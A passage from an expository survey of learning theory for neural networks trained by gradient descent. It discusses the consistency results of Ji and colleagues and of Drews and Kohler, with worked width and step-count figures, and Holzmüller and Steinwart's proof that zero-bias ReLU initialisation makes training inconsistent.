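Let L_i(V) be the empirical risk that weights V would have if every neuron were on for exactly the training inputs that switch it on at step i. With this pattern fixed, the output is linear in V, so L_i is convex. For a step size η of at most 4/ρ², convexity leads to

‖A_{i+1} − Z‖² ≤ ‖A_i − Z‖² + 2η(L_i(Z) − L_i(A_{i+1})).

So if the new weights have a higher risk than Z, the step must have brought them closer to Z. Adding up the first t steps gives what is known as a regret inequality:

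‖A_t − Z‖² + 2η Σ L_i(A_{i+1}) ≤ ‖A₀ − Z‖² + 2η Σ L_i(Z).

Suppose for now that the pattern never changes, so that every L_i equals the empirical risk R_n. Dropping the first term and dividing by 2ηt shows that the average empirical risk along the path is at most R_n(Z) + M²/(8t). The empirical risk of the returned weights is no higher than this average.

The same inequality limits how far the weights can travel. Dropping the sum on the left gives

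‖A_t − Z‖² ≤ (M² + 8t·R_n(Z))/ρ²,

so the weights stay within a distance B of the start, where B is of order (M + √t)/ρ. If the labels are noise-free, R_n(Z) can be close to zero and the √t term becomes unimportant. With noisy labels R_n(Z) stays positive, so the bound on the distance keeps growing with t. The rest of the proof needs the weights to stay close to the start, which is why it limits the number of steps.

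In reality some neurons switch on or off. For an input x of length 1 and any r > 0, neuron j can switch only if a_j·x started within r of zero or its weights moved by at least r. About rm neurons start that close, and at most B²/r² can move that far, because the squared moves of all the neurons add up to at most B². Taking r = (B²/m)^(1/3) makes both counts equal to B^(2/3)·m^(2/3), which is a small share of the m neurons in a wide network. These switches then change the output by at most about ρB^(4/3)/m^(1/6).

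Earlier proofs made this comparison only at the training inputs. To bound the risk on new examples, Ji and colleagues needed it to hold at every possible input at once. They placed a fine grid over the input space, proved the bound at each grid point, and showed that little can change between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d, but only the logarithm of that number enters the bound.

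If two functions differ by at most τ at every input, their logistic risks differ by a factor of at most e^τ. Replacing the network with its linear version therefore multiplies the risk by a factor close to 1.

The last step compares the risk with the empirical risk. For linear predictors whose weights lie within B of their initial values, the gap is of order ρB/√n, up to logarithms and factors that depend on d. The width enters only through a logarithm. The classical bounds require (m log n)/n to go to zero, but this bound depends on how far the weights move, so the network can have far more neurons than there are examples.

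### The error bound

Theorem 1.1 of the paper puts these pieces together. With probability at least 1 − 25δ, the returned network f̂ satisfies

R(f̂) − R* ≤ [R(f_U) − R*] + (e^(τ₁+τ₀) − 1)·R(f_U) + e^(τ₁)·M²/(8t) + e^(τ₁)·(ρB + M)·τ_n,

provided that τ₁ ≤ 2. The sizes below leave out constants and logarithms, including those of 1/δ.

| Error | Where it comes from | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model error, R(f_U) − R* | f_U is not exactly the ideal output | as small as desired, by choice of U |
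| Sampling error, τ₀ | finite width and the random starting output | ρd + M√d/m^(1/4) |
| Linearisation error, τ₁ | neurons that switch on or off | ρB^(4/3)·√d/m^(1/6) |
| Optimisation error | a limited number of steps | M²/t |
| Generalisation error | a limited sample | (ρB + M)·d^(3/2)/√n |

The width needed for an excess risk of order ε depends on what is known about the distribution. If some reference model has a risk of at most ε, which requires almost noise-free labels, a width of about M⁸ is enough, because the errors τ₀ and τ₁ multiply a risk that is already small and so don't need to shrink. This recovers results like the one in Ji and Telgarsky's *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019), where the width grows only like a power of a logarithm.

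For noisy labels, a width of about 1/ε⁸ is enough if M is known and the rule considers only weights within M/ρ of their initial values. If M is unknown, the width rises to about 1/ε^(40/3). For ε = 0.01, these widths are about 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶. Ji and colleagues state that 1/ε² examples suffice in all these cases. But when M is unknown, their bound on the generalisation error is of order √(t/n), where t is about 1/ε, so it requires about 1/ε³ examples.

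### The schedule

Corollary 2.3 turns the bound into a complete learning rule that requires no knowledge of the distribution. The user picks a number ξ between 0 and 1 and uses it for every sample size. The table gives the settings for ξ = 1/2.

| Setting | Formula | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width m | n^(40(1−ξ)/3) | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Output scale ρ | m^(−1/8) | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
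| Step size η | 4/ρ² | 400,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Number of steps t | n^(1−ξ)/8 | about 4 | 125 |

For every distribution with bounded inputs, the logistic risk and the probability of a wrong label then both converge to their Bayes values with probability one.

To prove this, fix ε and choose a U whose risk is within ε/2 of the Bayes risk. Since U depends on neither the sample nor the starting weights, it can stay the same as n grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the optimisation and linearisation errors shrink like n^(−(1−ξ)) and the generalisation error like n^(−ξ/2). The sampling error also vanishes. Applying the theorem with δ = 1/n² at each n gives the failure probabilities a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the excess risk exceeds ε only finitely often. The sample size beyond which it stays at or below ε depends on the distribution through M, which can be arbitrarily large.

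Nobody could build a network with 10²⁰ neurons. The required width is so large because the linearisation error decreases very slowly as width grows. With ρ = m^(−1/8), the error is of order t^(2/3)/m^(1/8), and making it as small as 1/t requires m = t^(40/3). Changing ξ doesn't help, because the schedule always sets m = (8t)^(40/3), so even a single step of training requires about a trillion neurons. At ξ = 0.9, the width for 1,000 examples is only 10,000, but the schedule prescribes 0.25 steps, so the network isn't trained at all.

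These widths are sufficient for the proof, but a much narrower network may also be consistent. The theorem does not guarantee that the prescribed network works well with 1,000 examples. The version with explicit constants requires τ₁ ≤ 2, but at n = 1,000 and ξ = 1/2, τ₁ is above 100 even with a single input variable. For the same ξ, the bound is uninformative at least until n passes 10¹⁵, because below that its generalisation error term alone exceeds log 2, the logistic risk of a function that is zero everywhere.

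### Calibrated probabilities

A classifier can choose the right label at every input and still report wrong probabilities, for example 99% where the true probability is 60%. Ji and colleagues prove that their rule gets the probabilities right too. The network's estimate of p(x) is q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The excess logistic risk equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated label probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality gives

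R(f) − R* ≥ 2E|q(X) − p(X)|².

An excess logistic risk of 0.005 therefore means the predicted probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most five percentage points. Under the schedule, this error tends to zero with probability one, so the network is calibrated in the limit.

### A check on handwritten digits

The theorem would have little practical relevance if every accurate reference model for real data had a huge M. Ji and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They fixed a large width, froze the on/off patterns of the starting weights, and trained the resulting linear predictor to distinguish two digits. They stopped when the norm of its weights divided by √n reached about 1/2. This ratio stands in for M/√n, the main quantity in the generalisation error. The test error was about 0.01 for telling 1 from 5 and about 0.08 for the harder task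 of telling 3 from 5.

The experiment shows that fairly accurate predictors of moderate size exist for these two tasks, and that predictors of the same size have a larger error on the harder task. Ji and colleagues conclude that their techniques can give an informative bound, but this is true only if one ignores the constants and the dimension. The full generalisation error contains the factor 80·(d log(…))^(3/2), which exceeds a million for images of 784 pixels. The experiment also didn't train a network in the usual sense, because it froze the on/off patterns.

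### Is early stopping necessary?

The theorem shows that early stopping is sufficient. The bound can become very large if training continues too long, but Ji and colleagues attribute part of this to their method, which stops working far from the starting weights. They show that early stopping matters for a class of one-dimensional classifiers, but do not extend the result to neural networks.

The evidence is stronger for linear models. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and at least as many dimensions as examples. It assumes the true probabilities have the logistic form 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)) for some fixed w*. If gradient descent stops at a suitable time, the excess logistic risk tends to zero for every such problem. Without stopping, the logistic risk goes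 to infinity and the error in the estimated probabilities stays above a positive constant.

The reason is that, with so many dimensions, a linear function can label every training example correctly, including the noisy ones. Doubling the weights of such a function lowers its training loss, so gradient descent increases them without limit, and the estimated probabilities approach 0 or 1. Stopping early keeps the weights small, much as a penalty on their squared size would. Wu and colleagues show that early stopping and the penalty, with matching settings, give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart.

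Early stopping is less clearly necessary if only the predicted labels matter. For some of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess classification risk of at least a constant times 1/√(log n). This lower bound tends to zero, so it doesn't rule out consistency, but getting the excess risk below a small ε takes a number of examples exponential in 1/ε². Early stopping needs only polynomially many under mild conditions. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) shows a similar gap for two Gaussian classes with randomly flipped labels, where early stopping attains the best possible rate for several families of covariances. In both papers, the stopping time depends on the unknown distribution. The schedule for networks depends only on n, but it requires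 extremely wide networks.

### Training ends before the features change

In the case with 1,000 examples, the copy of the reference model moves each neuron by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ times M. Almost every neuron is on for the same inputs before and after training, so the tangent kernel barely changes. The proof would work equally well for a linear model on random features, so it can't explain why a trained network might do better than random features. Ji and colleagues list that question as an open problem.

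Later papers extend the analysis to deeper networks or prove faster rates. No rate can hold for every distribution, so any theorem with a rate has to restrict the distribution. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with L layers and trains all the hidden layers. It proves that if the gradients at the starting weights separate the two classes with a margin γ, the average logistic risk along the training path is at most of order L⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for one hidden layer, with a rate of 1/(nγ²). Noisy labels violate the margin condition, because a large sample contains almost identical inputs with opposite labels.

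Li and colleagues also have a more general bound that doesn't assume a margin, but it doesn't give consistency for noisy labels either, because it contains the risk of a reference network multiplied by a factor of order L⁴. If the Bayes risk is positive, the bound stays well above it however large the sample is. The corresponding factor in Ji and colleagues' theorem is e^(τ₁+τ₀), which tends to 1.

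Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the width conditions are far from necessary, at least on easy data. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict a noiseless label that depends on only two of the d input coordinates. With n training examples, the test error was about 0.15d²/n. Some runs used 64 examples, for which the theorem requires a width of at least 64³, or about 260,000.

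*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the best possible rates for deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in n, d and L, but under assumptions about the smoothness of the target and the complexity of the kernel. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized convolutional neural network* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter, 2024) bounds the gap between the misclassification risk after gradient descent and the lowest possible risk for convolutional image classifiers. None of these later theorems establishes consistency for every distribution.

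## Can gradient descent reach the best regression function for every distribution?

Gradient descent can also reach the regression function f* for every distribution with finite E[Y²]. Drews and Kohler proved this in a 2022 preprint, published in a journal in 2024. They train a deep network under squared loss, and the expected excess risk of their estimator tends to zero even if the inputs are unbounded and f* is discontinuous everywhere. This is weak universal consistency, whereas Ji and colleagues proved strong consistency for their classifier.

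### The network and its training

The network consists of m small networks computed in parallel. Each of these subnetworks takes the whole input x and returns one number g_j(x), and the prediction is the weighted sum

f(x) = Σ w_j g_j(x), with j running from 1 to m.

Each subnetwork has L layers of r neurons, except the last layer, which has one. The activation is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so every g_j(x) lies between 0 and 1. As the sample size increases, m grows while L and r stay fixed. The w_j are the output weights, and the subnetworks' weights and biases are the inner weights.

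All output weights start at zero, so the untrained network predicts zero everywhere. The inner weights start at independent random values, uniform between −n^τ and n^τ in the first layer, for some fixed τ > 0, and between −20d(log n)² and 20d(log n)² in later layers.

Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, inner and output, to lower

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ |f(X_i) − Y_i|² · 1{X_i is in the cube} + c Σ w_j².

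The cube contains the inputs whose coordinates all lie between −a log n and a log n, for a constant a. The last term penalizes large output weights, with a constant c > 0 that does not depend on n. After training, the rule clips predictions to between −b log n and b log n, for a constant b, and predicts zero outside the cube. These limits keep a few extreme inputs or responses from distorting the estimate. The error they cause vanishes as n grows, because the limits grow with n.

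### The theorem

Drews and Kohler prove that this rule is weakly universally consistent under the conditions in the table. The last column gives the boundary value of each condition for 1,000 examples with one input variable, L = 2 and r = 2, with any unspecified constant set to 1.

| Setting | Condition | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers L | at least 2 | 2 |
| Neurons per layer r | at least 2d | 2 |
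| Subnetworks m | m/(n^r log n) → ∞, and m/n^κ → 0 for some κ | 6.9 million |
| First-layer range n^τ | 0 < τ < 1/(d + 1) | below 32 |
| Step size η | at most 1/(m^(3/2)·(log n)^(10L+10)) | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Number of steps T | a constant times (log n)/η | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The number of steps is only a factor of order log n larger than the reciprocal of the step size. The proof uses this relation twice.

Each subnetwork in the example has 8 weights, including its output weight, so the whole network has about 55 million. The preprint's formula gives 76 million because it counts r neurons in the last layer instead of one. At a billion billion steps per second, training would take about 60 billion years. Much of that time comes from the factor (log n)³⁰, which is about 10²⁵ at n = 1,000 and stays above n³ until n passes 3 × 10¹⁵. More input variables make the network much larger, because r must be at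 least 2d. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples, n^r log n is about 7 × 10⁶⁰.

These figures only illustrate the conditions. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee that such a network predicts well at n = 1,000, or that a smaller one would predict badly. It does apply to networks of finite size, and *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) places it among analyses of concrete finite-width networks.

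The theorem also covers classification, since a universally consistent regression rule can be turned into a universally consistent classifier.

### Some subnetworks are useful from the start

The proof first replaces f* with a bounded continuous function h that is close to it in mean square. It then divides a large cube into N small cubes and replaces h with a step function that is constant on each. A network could reproduce the step function if it had a subnetwork for each small cube that returned 1 inside that cube and 0 outside.

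A subnetwork with the right inner weights comes close to this. A logistic neuron with a large weight approximates a step function, so for each coordinate one neuron can switch on where the small cube begins and another can switch off where it ends. This takes 2d neurons, which is why r must be at least 2d. A neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs, with a bias that keeps it near 0 unless all 2d are near 1. Any further layers pass the value on. The subnetwork's output is then within 1/n of the correct value, except in thin strips along the faces of the small cube. The proof shifts the grid so that inputs rarely fall in these strips.

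Random starting weights can produce such a subnetwork because the construction has some tolerance: it still works if every inner weight is off by as much as log n. A first-layer weight comes from a range of length 2n^τ, so it lands within log n of its target with probability (log n)/n^τ. Each subnetwork has r(d + 1) weights of this kind, and its remaining inner weights lower the probability only by a power of log n. Since τ(d + 1) < 1, the probability that all of them land close enough is above 1/n^r once n is large. Among n^r log n independent subnetworks, the probability that none succeeds is then at most

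(1 − 1/n^r)^(n^r log n) ≤ 1/n.

The proof needs N³ useful subnetworks rather than one. But N stays fixed as n grows, and m grows faster than n^r log n, so a single random initialisation eventually contains enough of them without restarts.

None of this can happen at n = 1,000. With one input variable, the coarsest grid the proof allows has five intervals, and a useful subnetwork for that grid needs first-layer weights of about 760, but all the starting weights in that layer are below 32. Even with τ close to its upper limit of 1/2, the starting range does not reach the required size until n is about 20 million.

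### Training finds the output weights

If the inner weights stayed fixed, F would be a convex quadratic function of the output weights, and gradient descent could easily minimise it. The inner weights do change, but only a little.

With a small enough step size, each step lowers F by at least the squared distance that the weights move, divided by 2η. F cannot fall below zero, so the squared distances of all the steps add up to at most 2ηF₀, where F₀ is the starting value of F. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance is at most

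√(2ηT·F₀).

The output weights start at zero, so F₀ is at most the average of the squared responses. Because ηT is of order log n, all the weights together move a distance of at most order √(log n) if F₀ stays bounded, however many weights there are. Taking many more steps would weaken this bound.

The printed proof has a small gap at this point. A few huge responses can make F₀ large, so the proof assumes only that F₀ is at most of order (log n)³. The weights can then move a distance of order (log n)², but the construction tolerates only log n. The gap can be closed without changing the theorem. F₀ still exceeds (log n)^2.1 rarely enough for the proof, and this smaller bound limits the movement to about (log n)^1.55. Steeper neurons in the first layer then let the useful subnetworks tolerate this movement.

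Now let θ be the current weights and let θ* have the same inner weights but better output weights, namely those that combine the useful subnetworks into the step function and give all the others weight zero. The penalty makes F strongly convex in the output weights, which implies

‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 4c(F(θ) − F(θ*)).

So the gradient can be small only if the current output weights are already almost as good as the better ones. Each step lowers F by at least η/2 times the squared gradient, which gives

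F(θ_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − 2cη)F(θ_t) + 2cη F(θ*_t).

Each step thus replaces a small share of the current value with the value at θ*. After T steps, the starting value F₀ has a weight of at most e^(−2cηT), which is a negative power of n because ηT is a constant times log n. The rest is a weighted average of the values F(θ*_t), which are all close to the Bayes risk when the grid is fine and n is large. With only 1/η steps, F₀ would keep a fixed weight and this argument would fail.

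### Why the network does not overfit

Farago and Lugosi's theorem applies only when a network has far fewer neurons than there are examples, and this network has far more neurons than examples. Drews and Kohler control its estimation error through the size of its weights instead of the number of neurons.

The logistic function has bounded derivatives of every order. If the weights are bounded too, so are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, and a function with bounded derivatives is close to a polynomial on any small enough region. To approximate every network that training could produce, it is enough to divide the input cube into small regions and use one polynomial on each. Up to logarithms, the number of regions is at most of order

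n^(τd)·(C/ε)^(d/k),

where ε is the permitted error, k is the number of derivatives that the argument uses, and C bounds the sum of the absolute output weights.

C may be as large as √m, up to logarithms. But m grows no faster than a power of n, and we can choose any k, so a large enough k makes the second factor grow as slowly as we like. The first factor grows more slowly than n because τd < d/(d + 1). The number of regions is therefore a vanishing fraction of the sample size, and the difference between the risk and the empirical risk tends to zero even though there are many more weights than samples.

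This argument requires the activation to be smooth. A ReLU network has kinks, so its higher derivatives do not exist everywhere, and the same bound would not apply.

### Representation guessing

The outputs g_1(x), …, g_m(x) are the network's representation of x, the features from which it computes a prediction. In this proof, some of the random subnetworks happen to compute useful features, and gradient descent gives them suitable output weights. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing". People often credit the success of deep learning to representation learning, in which training shapes the features to suit the task, but the proof does not rely on it.

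The phrase and much of the technique come from *The Smoking Gun* (Braun, Kohler and colleagues, 2021), which studies networks with one hidden layer of about √n logistic neurons. For large n, these networks have fewer weights than training examples. The inner weights start at random values, and gradient descent takes about n^1.75 steps of size about n^(−1.25). If the Fourier transform of f* falls off fast enough, the expected excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This condition excludes many distributions, so the result does not establish universal consistency.

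Braun and colleagues noticed that their proof did not need gradient descent to improve the inner weights. So they left those weights at their random values, computed the output weights by linear least squares, and proved the same rate for this simpler estimator.

They also compared the least-squares rule on guessed features with standard networks on simulated data. The networks had one, three or six hidden layers, and all their weights were trained with the Adam optimiser. The 24 test cases combined six functions of 6 to 10 variables, samples of 200 or 400 examples, and two noise levels. The least-squares rule had the lowest error in 15 cases, and for one function its error was less than a tenth of the next best. For another function, ReLU networks with six hidden layers did better than the rule in every case.

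### Does the penalty do the work?

Drews and Kohler penalize the weights to make F strongly convex in the output weights. Such penalties are a classical way to prevent overfitting, which might suggest that consistency comes from the penalty and has little to do with gradient descent, but they write that theirs is "not really used to control the complexity of our estimate".

It may seem surprising that the penalty does no harm. Its constant c doesn't shrink as n grows, so one would expect it to pull the predictions towards zero even with unlimited data. The network avoids this by spreading each output weight over many copies. A weight of 1 on one subnetwork adds c to F, while weights of 0.01 on each of 100 identical subnetworks give the same prediction and add only c/100. The proof uses N² near-copies for each of the N small cubes. If |h| is at most B, the total penalty is at most

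c·N³·(B/N²)² = cB²/N,

which vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

In a later paper, *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, Drews and Kohler (2023) train the same kind of network on the empirical risk without the penalty. They prove that it is weakly consistent for every distribution with bounded inputs and finite E[Y²]. They assume that the regression function is smooth only when they prove convergence rates. As with Ji and colleagues' theorem, the arctangent removes the restriction to bounded inputs.

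Without the penalty, the empirical risk is still convex in the output weights for any fixed inner weights, but it may not be strongly convex. The proof therefore follows the distance to a good set of output weights u, much as Ji and colleagues did for hidden weights. The number of steps is now exactly 1/η, and the final empirical risk is at most

R_n(u, v₀) + D·‖u‖·√(2F₀) + ‖u‖²/2 + F₀/T.

v₀ denotes the starting inner weights, and D bounds how strongly changes in the inner weights affect the empirical risk. Spreading the output weights over many copies makes ‖u‖ small, and the number of copies grows fast enough to make the second and third terms vanish. The fourth vanishes because T grows. This proof also avoids the gap in the earlier one because the first term uses the starting inner weights.

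The conditions on the network are somewhat different. The first-layer weights start in a range of order n^(1/(d+1))·(log n)², and m must grow faster than n^(r+2). For 1,000 examples with one input, L = 2 and r = 2, n^(r+2) comes to a trillion subnetworks, compared with 7 million under the earlier condition. The number of steps falls to about 2 × 10³², because the conditions contain a smaller power of log n.

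So the penalty isn't necessary for consistency. The theorem with the penalty limits the training time ηT to a constant times log n, and the theorem without it limits ηT to 1. Neither theorem covers a network trained until it fits the sample exactly.

### Is this a random feature method?

One objection is that the theorem is really about a random feature method, which draws its features at random, leaves them unchanged, and fits only the output weights. This objection is largely correct, and Kohler's later work supports it.

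Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, trains all the weights of a similar network and proves a nearly optimal rate for smooth regression functions. His analysis allows gradient descent to improve the inner weights locally, but he remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights, and he relates this to random feature networks. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* likewise describes the learning of inner weights in this line of work as "not important".

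The proof of universal consistency also works with frozen inner weights, and is simpler. The useful subnetworks stay useful because their inner weights don't change, the bounds on the weights still hold, and F is exactly convex in the output weights. Under the theorem's conditions, training the inner weights does no harm, but the theorem gives no evidence that it helps.

Freezing the inner weights also makes gradient descent unnecessary. Minimising F over the output weights is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Its exact solution requires solving only n linear equations in n unknowns, however many subnetworks there are. For 1,000 examples, a laptop can solve them in under a second once the features have been computed, whereas the theorem for gradient descent requires about 10³⁶ steps for the same guarantee.

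## How can training settle on a wrong function however much data it gets?

Training can settle on a wrong function if gradient descent reaches a poor fit where the gradient is zero. More data won't help if this happens with almost every large sample. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that it does for ReLU networks with one hidden layer when all the biases start at zero, as they do in a widely used initialisation method. The network gets wider as the sample grows, so it could represent a nearly optimal function, but gradient descent doesn't find one.

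### Every bend starts at zero

With one input, neuron i of the network f(x) = c + Σ w_i φ(a_i x + b_i) bends at x = −b_i/a_i. For this network, the initialisation method that Kaiming He and three colleagues proposed in 2015 draws each a_i from a normal distribution with variance 2 and each w_i from one with variance 2/m. It sets c and every b_i to zero, so all m neurons initially bend at x = 0. Neurons with positive a_i are then active only for positive inputs, and those with negative a_i only for negative inputs. The network's initial graph therefore consists of two half-lines that meet at the origin, however wide the network is.

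To fit a curve, the network has to move some bends into the region where the data lie. Until a bend passes a training input, the network is a straight line p₊x + q₊ on the positive training inputs, with

p₊ = Σ w_i a_i and q₊ = c + Σ w_i b_i,

where both sums run over the neurons with a_i > 0. The other neurons give a line p₋x + q₋ on the negative inputs. These four numbers determine the prediction at every training input, although the network has 3m + 1 weights.

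Let s₊ be the sum of the errors Y_j − f(X_j) over the positive training inputs, divided by n, and let r₊ be the same sum with each error multiplied by X_j. Holzmüller and Steinwart halve the squared loss, which removes a factor of 2 from the gradient. A step of size η then changes the weights of a neuron with a_i > 0 by

Δa_i = η r₊ w_i, Δb_i = η s₊ w_i, Δw_i = η(r₊ a_i + s₊ b_i),

and changes c by η(s₊ + s₋).

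The least-squares line through the positive training points is the line for which r₊ and s₊ are both zero. So if the network reaches the least-squares line on each side before any bend reaches the data, all these changes are zero and training stops, however large the individual errors are. The network is then at a local minimum, because it would still be straight on each side after any small change in the weights, and no other pair of lines has a lower empirical risk.

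### An example with six points

Holzmüller and Steinwart illustrate the problem with the points (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). For the three points with positive inputs, the responses sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the products of inputs and responses sum to 1·1 + 2·(−2) + 3·1 = 0. The least-squares line for these points is therefore zero, and the same is true for the three points with negative inputs. The best pair of half-lines thus predicts zero at all six points, with an empirical risk of (1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1)/6 = 2. The value in the paper is 1 because the loss there is halved.

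Five neurons are enough to fit all six points exactly:

f(x) = −1 + 3φ(x + 3) − 6φ(x + 2) + 4φ(x + 1) − 4φ(x − 1) + 6φ(x − 2).

A wider network can compute the same function by giving the extra neurons zero output weights, but gradient descent almost never finds this solution. For any γ below 1/2, the probability that the empirical risk ever falls below 2 is at most a constant times m^(−γ), where m is the network's width, so a wider network is more likely to fail.

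Now suppose each training example is one of these six points, picked at random. There is no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero. A 1-nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors once all six points have appeared, and the probability that they have is above 99.9% after 50 examples. A wide network trained by gradient descent on millions of examples will most likely still have a risk of at least 2.

### Slopes learn faster than intercepts

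The bends fail to reach the data because the slopes p₊ and p₋ adjust much faster than the biases. While the biases are close to zero, one step changes the slope and the intercept by about

Δp₊ ≈ η r₊(Σ a_i² + Σ w_i²) and Δq₊ ≈ η s₊ Σ w_i² + η(s₊ + s₋).

The sum of the a_i² is of order m, because about m/2 of its terms are of order 1. The sum of the w_i² is of order 1, because each term is of order 1/m. Training can change a slope by adjusting all the output weights at once, but the output layer has only one bias.

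Let v be the vector of four differences between the network's slopes and intercepts and those of the least-squares lines. As long as no bend reaches the data, v follows the recursion

v_{k+1} = (I − ηAM)v_k.

M contains averages of 1, X and X² over the two sides, and A depends on the weights but hardly changes during training. The matrix AM has two eigenvalues of order m and two of order 1. Each training step shrinks the error component for an eigenvalue λ to 1 − ηλ times its previous size.

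For the six points and a width of 1,000, two eigenvalues are about 2,300 and the others are about 0.21 and 0.07. With the step size of about 0.4/m that Holzmüller and Steinwart use for these data, the fast parts of the error almost vanish within a few steps, but the slow parts need more than 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

A bias moves only while s₊ or s₋ differs from zero. Over the whole of training, it moves by at most the largest value of |w_i| times the sum of all the η|s|. Since η Σ (1 − ηλ)^k = 1/λ, a part of the error that starts at size C adds about C/λ to that sum:

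- The fast parts start at order 1 and have λ of order m, so they add about 1/m.
- The slow parts have λ of order 1, so they add about as much as their starting size. If the least-squares lines pass through the origin, the intercepts are already correct at the start, and the slow parts start at order 1/m.

The sum is then of order 1/m. Because the output weights are of order 1/√m, each bias moves by at most about m^(−3/2), ignoring factors of m raised to arbitrarily small powers. The same bound holds for each a_i, while c and each w_i move by at most about 1/m.

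A bend lies at −b_i/a_i, so it can still move a long way if its a_i is tiny. The smallest of m random values |a_i| is typically about 1/m, so the farthest bend is about m^(−3/2)/m^(−1) = m^(−1/2) from zero. Ignoring constants, at a width of 10,000 a typical bend moves by a millionth and the farthest one by a hundredth. A bend can reach an input at distance 1 only if some |a_i| is as small as m^(−3/2), which has a probability of about m^(−1/2).

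### Which distributions and schedules fail

For a fixed data set like the six points, the argument holds at any large width, including widths far above the number of examples. For random samples, Holzmüller and Steinwart assume that the distribution is bounded and meets four conditions:

- The inputs take more than one value on each side of zero.
- No inputs fall within some distance of zero.
- The least-squares line for the distribution passes through the origin on each side.
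- The regression function is not a pair of half-lines, and even the best pair has a risk above the Bayes risk.

Gradient descent is inconsistent for every such distribution if the width m_n tends to infinity but grows no faster than n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, and the step size is much smaller than 1/m_n. The probability that the excess risk stays above a positive constant tends to one for any stopping time, so early stopping does not make gradient descent consistent. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant instead of replacing them with zero.

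The condition on the step size excludes few workable schedules, because steps much larger than 1/m would make the fast parts of the error grow. The condition on the width is needed because the least-squares lines of a random sample miss the origin by about 1/√n, even if those of the distribution pass through it. Correcting this intercept error in the slow part of training moves each bias by about 1/√(mn), which shifts the bend of a neuron with a_i near 1/m by about √(m/n). This shift tends to zero only if the width grows more slowly than the sample. The theorem therefore does not cover random samples with at least as many neurons as examples.

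A second corollary allows a few inputs near zero. It assumes that the probability of an input within a distance x of zero is at most of order x^β. The closest of n inputs is then typically at least n^(−1/β) from zero, and the farthest bend is at about m^(−1/2) or √(m/n), whichever is larger. Both m^(−1/2) and √(m/n) are smaller than n^(−1/β) if the width m is n^γ with γ between 2/β and 1 − 2/β, and the corollary proves inconsistency in exactly this range. For β = 8, γ can be anything between 1/4 and 3/4. The range is empty unless β > 4, so the density of the inputs has to drop very steeply towards zero. The corollary doesn't cover a normal distribution centred at zero, which has β = 1.

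The failure extends to networks with several inputs, so no schedule of this kind is universally consistent in any dimension. A one-dimensional distribution on which training fails can be placed along a line through the origin of d-dimensional space. Only the component of each hidden weight vector along that line then affects the predictions, and gradient descent changes only that component. The network therefore trains exactly like a network with one input and fails in the same way.

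### Experiments

The theorem does not give the width at which the failure becomes likely. Holzmüller and Steinwart tested this by training networks of width m on n = m² examples from the six points, with 10,000 trials for each estimate. They counted how often a bend left the interval from −1 to 1, because the network stays a line on each side of the interval unless one does. Even for small networks, this probability fell roughly like m^(−1/2), as the theory predicts.

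Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, gave similar results with batches of 16. These experiments used early stopping, which ended training when the error on a separate sample no longer improved. Without early stopping, the random variation between batches might eventually move a bend to the data. Early stopping also made plain gradient descent less likely to move a bend out of the interval, most clearly at the small step size of 0.01/m, because some bends move only late in training.

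Another experiment added a constant Δ to every response, so that the least-squares lines no longer passed through the origin. The probability then stopped following the m^(−1/2) pattern as the width grew, but for small networks and small shifts it was about as low as before. The intercept error is now about 1/m + |Δ|, so a shift of 0.01 makes little difference until the width is well above 100. Even at larger widths, few bends reach the data. By the same reasoning as before, the biases move by about |Δ|/√m, which is enough to bring a bend to the data only for the roughly |Δ|√m neurons with the smallest |a_i|. With Δ = 0.01 and 10,000 neurons, that is about one neuron.

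The last experiment used two-dimensional inputs that do not all lie on one line. The data are 33 points on 11 rays from the origin, with points on each ray at distances 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and responses 1, −2 and 1. The least-squares line along each ray is zero everywhere, so a network that is linear along every ray has a mean squared error of at least 2, although a perfect fit exists.

Holzmüller and Steinwart trained networks of width 128 to 8,192 on these data for a million passes each, with 1,000 runs. The probability that a bend reached a data point was higher than with one input, but it still fell as the width grew. In many of the runs where a bend did reach a point, the error never dropped even a millionth below the lowest error possible for functions that are straight on every ray. These results are evidence that the failure does not depend on inputs lying along one line, though no theorem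 covers this case.

### How special are the failing distributions?

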